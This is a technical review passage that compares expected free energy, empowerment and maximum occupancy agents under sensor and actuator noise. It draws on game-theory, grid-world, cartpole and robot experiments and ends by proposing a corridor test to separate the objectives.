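Noise is harder to separate from ignorance when the unknown process is another agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns nothing. Mahadew and Shock had active inference agents play 5,000 rounds of this game and reversed each player's chosen move with a fixed probability ε, so a defection could be either a reversed move or a hostile choice.

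They compared an intention-inferring agent with a face-value agent. The intention-inferring agent treats the intended moves as hidden states and the executed moves as noisy observations of them. The players' slips are actuator noise, but this agent's model includes them in p(o|s). The face-value agent treats the executed moves as the states, so it can't represent an opponent who meant to make a different move.

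The intention-inferring agent knows ε and learns its opponent's habits by counting. If it expects cooperation with probability p and then sees a defection, Bayes' rule gives

P(slip) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

A defection is more likely to be a slip than intentional whenever p is greater than 1 − ε. With 10% noise (ε = 0.10), two copies of this agent that had just intended to cooperate expected each other to do so again with probability p = 0.91, which makes a defection 52% likely to be a slip. With 15% noise, p fell to 0.76 and the probability of a slip to 36%. For a given p, more noise makes a defection more likely to be a slip, but here it also lowered p.

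Against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, novelty worked as intended. With 10% noise, cooperating was much more informative than defecting between rounds 15 and 25, and the intention-inferring agent cooperated about 90% of the time. Once the novelty had faded, it continued to cooperate for the points. The face-value agent's state information gain never settled, because that agent treated every slip as a change of state. The same problem arises with the television when the designer treats its picture as a hidden state.

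When Mahadew and Shock removed both information terms, neither agent achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds. With both terms included, the intention-inferring agent reached 70% at 10% noise. Mahadew and Shock also report that this agent consistently did better than the face-value agent against tit-for-tat, but the advantage looks small, since both agents averaged 2.57 points per round at 10% noise in the shorter runs used for tuning.

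When two intention-inferring agents played each other, mutual cooperation fell from 60% of rounds at 10% noise to 25% at 15%. Cooperation among face-value agents declined gradually, and they scored higher at 15%. Mahadew and Shock argue that the intention-inferring agents could still recognize slips, since they calculate that an agent considering five rounds together would attribute up to two defections to noise at either noise level. But a run of slips could make one agent retaliate on purpose. The other agent correctly took this as hostile and retaliated too, and both learned to expect more hostility.

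The collapse depended on what the agents believed at the start. When agents began by expecting their opponent to reciprocate, they cooperated in 87%, 80% and 71% of rounds at 5%, 10% and 15% noise. Two players who always meant to cooperate would manage 90%, 81% and 72%, so these agents lost very little cooperation beyond what the slips themselves caused.

The comparison between the two agents also isn't entirely fair, because only the intention-inferring agent knew ε. It could not have learned ε just by watching its opponent. A player who never slips but chooses to defect at random in 10% of rounds produces the same pattern of moves as one who always means to cooperate and slips 10% of the time. But if the agent assumed that both players slip equally often, it could have estimated ε from its own slips, since it knows which moves it intended.

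In a second game, the stag hunt, the intention-inferring agent's advantage largely disappeared. Players in that game gain nothing by defecting against someone who cooperates, so it matters less whether a defection was deliberate.

### Planning for a wrong model

Novelty helps an agent that is unsure of its model, but a model can also be confidently wrong. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, propose an agent that plans for the worst model within a set distance of its own. If p̄ is the model it learned, it considers every alternative p for which

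D[ p(s′|s,a) ‖ p̄(s′|s,a) ] ≤ η(s,a)

The radius η sets how much the agent distrusts its model for each state and action. The agent finds the alternative model within this radius that gives the highest free energy, then chooses the policy that minimizes this worst-case free energy. Free energy here is the divergence from a reference model plus an expected cost. If the robot's model predicts that the wheel slips 10% of the time, slips raise the expected cost, and the radius is 0.1 bits, the robot plans as if the wheel slips 23% of the time.

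Shafiei and colleagues call this uncertainty about the model "ambiguity", which is closer to how economists use the word, and note that it differs from the ambiguity term in expected free energy.

The researchers tested the method on small wheeled robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robots learned their models from position data that the researchers had deliberately biased. With the robust method, the robots reached the goal in every simulated run, and the method also worked on a real robot. Without it, they crashed unless the shortest path was clear. When the model was correct, a robot with a radius of zero also succeeded, which supports the view that the biased model caused the crashes.

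In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the robust agent earned the highest average reward and never ended a run early by losing a healthy posture. The same agent with a radius of zero failed in about two of 30 runs (6%), so the difference in failures could be due to chance.

Too much caution can also be dangerous. When Shafiei and colleagues increased the radius by 50%, a wheeled robot drove into an obstacle. The radius was smallest at the goal, and it now outweighed the collision penalty, so the robot headed for the goal regardless of obstacles.

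The robust agent avoids actions whose effects its model may have wrong, whereas a novelty term would favor trying them. Its designers have to set the radius in advance. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that future agents might learn the radius, but to do so an agent would have to collect data in the places that a large radius makes it avoid.

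## Experiments that run both kinds of agent

Most comparisons so far rely on calculations, or on simulations of agents that follow only one of the two objectives. Three papers put an empowerment agent and an expected free energy agent in the same world. All three come from Rubén Moreno-Bote's group at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and they also include an agent that follows the group's own objective, the maximum occupancy principle (MOP).

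### The maximum occupancy principle

A MOP agent tries to keep its future as varied as possible. Starting from state s, it maximizes

V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) is the entropy of the next state after the agent has chosen, so it measures actuator noise. The weight β sets how much the agent values that noise, and the discount factor γ sets how much future steps count. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead.

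Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) prove in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that entropy is the only measure of variety that changes smoothly with probability, gives more credit for rarer paths, and adds up over successive steps.

The formula has no term for survival. But a dead agent's only option is staying dead, so its entropy is zero from then on. A MOP agent therefore eats to keep its options. If β is zero, noise matters to the agent only through its effect on later choices. If β is negative, the agent prefers predictable results, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that it then approximates an empowerment agent.

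### Two worlds without noise

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, compared the three objectives in a grid world and on a cartpole, a cart that carries a hinged pole. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe such a comparison in detail.

The grid has four rooms of 25 cells each, joined by doorways, with food in one corner of every room. The agent can move to any neighboring cell, including diagonally, or stay put. Each step uses one unit of energy. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and went back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells, and the food, which it needed when its energy ran low. The expected free energy agent looked 200 steps ahead and had almost flat preferences, very slightly favoring the food, and it stayed there. The MOP agent wandered through all four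 rooms, eating when it had to.

On the cartpole, an agent "dies" if the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The empowerment agent kept the pole near upright, because small pushes there lead to very different results. The expected free energy agent also kept the pole at small angles, although it had no preference among the states where it was alive. The MOP agent swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing.

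MOP agents were almost certain to choose more varied actions, because they maximize action variety. Their wide coverage of the grid is a more substantial result, since an agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the grid.

These experiments, however, provide very little evidence about the effects of noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that if every action has only one possible result and the agent sees the state perfectly, minimizing expected free energy is the same as maximizing an ordinary reward. A result that is certain has no entropy, so the risk of moving to state s′ is just −log p*(s′), and minimizing that risk is the same as maximizing a reward of log p*(s′). Under these conditions, neither of the two ways in which noise enters expected free energy is present.

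In *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, Kiefer objects that with full observation "the ambiguity term in the EFE [expected free energy] does no work", and that the usual reasons for active inference don't apply when there is nothing to infer. He adds that the 2024 experiments set β to zero by default, so they mostly tested MOP as a principle about actions alone.

Kiefer also disputes the claim that expected free energy agents always settle on one fixed course of action. The proof is correct for expected free energy alone. That quantity is linear in the action probabilities, so it is lowest when the agent always takes the best action, unless several actions tie for best. But many active inference models also reward policy entropy, which makes their agents choose somewhat randomly.

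Another objection to MOP's account of avoiding death is that, as Kiefer notes, dying raises physical entropy because the body comes apart. Suppose a living agent has five reliable actions, which give it at most 2.32 bits of entropy per step, while a dead one drifts at random among 16 states, which gives 4 bits. With β = 1, a MOP agent would choose death. With β = 0, it would still choose life, but only because the designer has already defined what being alive means through the list of available actions.

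### Two food sources that the agent can't see from a distance

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) answer the objection about full observation with an experiment on a 5×5 grid, which has a food source in each of two opposite corners, eight moves apart. The agent can store up to 30 units of energy, spends one per step, and gains 15 when it lands on a full source. The sources fill and empty at random. The agent's reading of a source is accurate when it is standing on that source, and equally likely to be full or empty when it is anywhere else. The agent always sees its own position and energy, and its moves never fail.

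The expected free energy agent has flat preferences over everything except running out of energy. Both this agent and the MOP agent use γ = 0.99. The empowerment agent looks five steps ahead, using fixed sequences of actions.

The expected free energy agent went to one source and stayed there. The empowerment agent also went to one source and stayed, apart from some exploration of nearby cells. Only the MOP agent kept traveling between the two sources.

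Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then varied the inverse temperature d, which sets how strictly the expected free energy agent follows its scores. The higher d is, the more often the agent takes the action with the best score. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 increased its average survival from 539 steps to 4,883, but it also made the agent explore less. Up to d = 1, the agent visited both sources in 80–85% of runs and typically saw 22 or 23 of the 25 cells. By d = 2.5, it reached the second source in only 5% of runs. The entropy of where the agent spent its time fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7, which is equivalent to going from about 15 equally used cells to 2.

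The fairest comparison with MOP is at d = 0.8, where the two agents lived about equally long and chose their actions about equally randomly.

| | MOP | Expected free energy, d = 0.8 | Expected free energy, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 | Almost none |
| Time spent on a source | 26% | 41% | 99.8% |
| Time two or more steps from a source | 42% | 22% | Under 1% |

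The MOP agent made a trip about every 75 steps, and the expected free energy agent made one about every 260. The expected free energy agent did not reach MOP's rate at any value of d.

Staying on a source is very safe in this world, because an agent with a full store starves only if it finds the source empty 30 times in a row. A trip to the other corner takes at least eight steps and ends at a source whose contents the agent can only guess. An agent whose objective favors survival but not variety therefore has little reason to make the trip.

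The results at low d also depend on the penalty for being dead, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose. The agent's one-in-a-million preference for running out of energy amounts to 13.8 nats of risk per step. Since death lasts forever, the matching total is 13.8/(1 − 0.99), or about 1,382 nats. They used 100 instead, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37, where 1 would mean that the agent liked being dead as much as being alive. With the full 1,382, the agent lived much longer but moved around much less. With no penalty and d up to about 2.5, it rated being nearly dead above having a full store, probably because only a living agent is penalized for ambiguity, at every step it spends away from the food.

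Mylonas and Moreno-Bote defend 100 as the value at which the agent both survives and explores, and they report how it behaves at the other values. The choice hardly matters at high d, so the finding that the agent settles at one source is solid, though the exact gap between 13.3 and 3.8 trips is less certain.

They also report a version in which visits are supposed to deplete the food. But with the listed parameters, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying at each step whether or not the agent is on it, so the two versions are the same. Presumably one of the numbers or equations is misprinted.

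### What the food world cannot separate

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that the source attracts the expected free energy agent because it minimizes both risk and ambiguity. That is true of their equations, but it means the experiment can't show how much the noisy readings matter.

At least three things draw the agent to the same cell. The food there keeps it alive. The reading there is accurate, which removes 1 bit of ambiguity at every step. The agent's next energy level is also random, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, because the source may have changed since the last step. With flat preferences among living states, this entropy lowers the agent's risk, just as entropy did for the television whose picture was a changing state.

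Deleting the ambiguity term would leave the other two attractions in place, so the agent might well stay where it was. A better test would move the accurate reading elsewhere, for example to a lookout cell in the middle of the grid from which the agent could see both sources but not eat. An agent that avoided ambiguity would spend time there, while one that sought only food would visit only when looking could help it choose where to eat.

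The empowerment agent must be drawn to the food source for a different reason, which is that its energy is part of what it observes at the end. Eating gives it more outcomes to choose between, and when its energy is low, its ability to act at all depends on food. If only its final position counted, it would prefer the middle of the grid, from which it can reach all 25 cells in five moves (4.64 bits), compared with only 19 from a corner (4.25 bits).

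The coin-flip readings contribute nothing to empowerment as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate it, because once the agent's final position and energy are known, a food reading adds no information about which actions led there. Sensor noise can still affect empowerment indirectly, since an agent that has just seen a full source can better predict how eating will change its energy than one that last saw the source ten steps ago. But a designer would learn almost nothing from this grid about how empowerment responds to a bad sensor.

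The agents' planning horizons also differ. The sources are eight moves apart and the empowerment agent plans only five moves ahead, so at one source it cannot take the other into account. Its failure to travel is therefore weak evidence about empowerment itself. Extending its horizon would take a lot of computation, but the other agents' horizons are easy to shorten. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.8 would give the MOP and expected free energy agents an effective horizon of about five steps. If the MOP agent then stopped traveling as well, the short horizon would be the more likely explanation for the empowerment agent's behavior.

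No move ever fails in the grid, so it has no unreliable actuators in the everyday sense, but the 2024 paper does include them.

### A room where moves have random results

In one version of the four-room grid, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the bottom right room noisy. Whatever the agent did there, it moved to a random neighboring cell or stayed where it was, and each outcome was equally likely. They describe this as a spatial version of the noisy television.

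A MOP agent with β above zero gains entropy from such a room, and agents with a larger β spent more time there. But an agent that can't control its movements can't reliably find food. As γ increased and the agent looked further ahead, it spent less time in the room. In the published version, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues add that a random region might represent true noise or the agent's own ignorance, and that the agent responds the same way to both.

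The noisy-room test included only MOP agents, but we can use the formulas for empowerment and expected free energy to work out what to expect from those agents. The table gives the score of a single step from a cell with eight open neighbors, a step that has nine possible results. It assumes that the MOP agent picks its actions at random and that the expected free energy agent has flat preferences. The expected free energy agent's score is the amount by which noise lowers its expected free energy.

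| Objective | Ordinary cell (bits) | Noisy cell (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, one step | 3.17 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0 | 3.17 |
| MOP, β = 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| MOP, β = 0.3 | 3.17 | 4.12 |
| MOP, β = −1 | 3.17 | 0 |

An empowerment agent should keep out of the noisy room. With a five-step horizon, its empowerment in most of that room is slightly above zero, because it might pass through a doorway by chance in time to regain control. In the corner with the food, five moves from the nearest doorway, its empowerment is exactly zero. In the middle of an ordinary room, it is at least 4.64 bits. An agent that started in the noisy room couldn't leave on purpose, but once it had left by chance, it wouldn't go back in.

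The expected free energy agent should be drawn to the room, at least at first. It sees its state perfectly, so there is no ambiguity, and each random move lowers its risk. If the doorways were shut, the random moves would have an average entropy of 2.81 bits. A preference for food could outweigh this only if the agent preferred the food cell to any other cell by a factor of more than seven. The very slight preference that kept the agent at the food in the deterministic grid would be far too weak.

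The risk of starvation could keep the agent away. In the closed room, it would land on the food about once every 42 steps on average, but a full store lasts only 100 steps, and longer gaps would not be rare. In the worst case, it gets 100 noisy steps and then dies. With γ = 0.99, the noise is worth about 123 nats. If the agent gives death a preference of one in a million, the discounted penalty for dying is about 506 nats, so it should stay out. With γ = 0.9, the noise is worth 19.5 nats and the penalty for dying 100 steps later is less than 0.01 nats. The agent should then go in, and it would be unable to steer by the time it noticed the danger.

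So an expected free energy agent with flat preferences should behave here much like a MOP agent that values state entropy. The noise should attract it if it is short-sighted and repel it if it looks far enough ahead. This also depends on the penalty for death. If the penalty were 100 nats, as in the food world, dying after 100 steps would count for only 37, and even the long-sighted agent would accept the noise.

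### Pushes that fail and legs that stumble

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran a second test of unreliable actions on the cartpole. On the right half of the track, each push failed with probability η, in which case the cart moved as though the agent had done nothing. MOP agents with β = 0 spent less time on the right as η increased. For agents with β = 1, time on the right first rose with η and then fell.

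Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this stochastic resonance, a term for systems that respond most strongly at an intermediate level of noise. A simpler possible explanation is that the reward for randomness peaks in the middle, because a push that fails half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that always works or always fails has none. An expected free energy agent with flat preferences would receive the same reward, and its time on the right might show the same rise and fall.

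The more often pushes fail on the right half of the track, the more reason an empowerment agent has to stay on the left. With perfect observations and five forces to choose from, including no push, its one-step empowerment on the right is 2.32 bits if pushes never fail, 1 bit if they fail half the time and zero if they always fail. Varying the failure rate would be a good way to tell the two objectives apart, particularly at η = 1, where pushes on the right always fail. There would be no noise in that half, so the expected free energy agent would get no reward for randomness there and its only reason to avoid it would be the danger, while empowerment would be at its minimum.

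In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, half of which disturbed its state at random. Each coordinate of the state was raised or lowered by a fixed percentage, with equal chance. With a 1% disturbance, MOP agents with β = 0 had no clear preference for either half, and those with β above zero preferred the noisy one. At 5% and 7%, agents with β at or near zero avoided the noise, which could make them fall. The larger disturbances increased the danger but not the entropy reward, because entropy depends on how probable the outcomes are and not on how far apart they are.

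### The missing experiment

A search, mainly of preprints since June 2024, found no published experiment that varies sensor noise and actuator noise separately for both empowerment and expected free energy agents. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, one of the closest matches, varies noise but has no expected free energy agent. Another, the study by Wilson and colleagues, measures empowerment in an agent that minimizes free energy, so it doesn't compare two separate agents.

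Wilson and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, which assumes the agent is free to choose any distribution of actions, from actual empowerment, which counts only the actions its goals and preferences allow. An experimenter could measure both for an expected free energy agent as the noise increases. If the agent moved toward noisy places, its potential empowerment should fall, and the drop would measure how much control it was giving up.

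A direct comparison wouldn't need a complicated world. The corridor robot could choose between three corridors with two cells each: one without noise, one where its commands misfire 10% of the time, and one where its camera is wrong 10% of the time. The agents would need equal horizons and no food, and the experimenter would record where each spent its time. For a robot that knows which cell it starts in, the formulas give these scores, with flat preferences over the two cells or over the two camera readings:

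| Corridor | Empowerment (bits) | Expected free energy, flat over cells (bits) | Expected free energy, flat over readings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% misfires | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10% camera errors | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1 |

The misfiring corridor has the same number in every column, but an empowerment agent maximizes its score and an expected free energy agent minimizes its score, so the empowerment agent should avoid that corridor and the expected free energy agent should prefer it. The empowerment agent and the expected free energy agent with preferences over cells should both avoid the foggy corridor, while the agent with preferences over readings should be indifferent to it. An experimenter who ran only one version of expected free energy could easily mistake a result specific to that version for a property of the whole theory.
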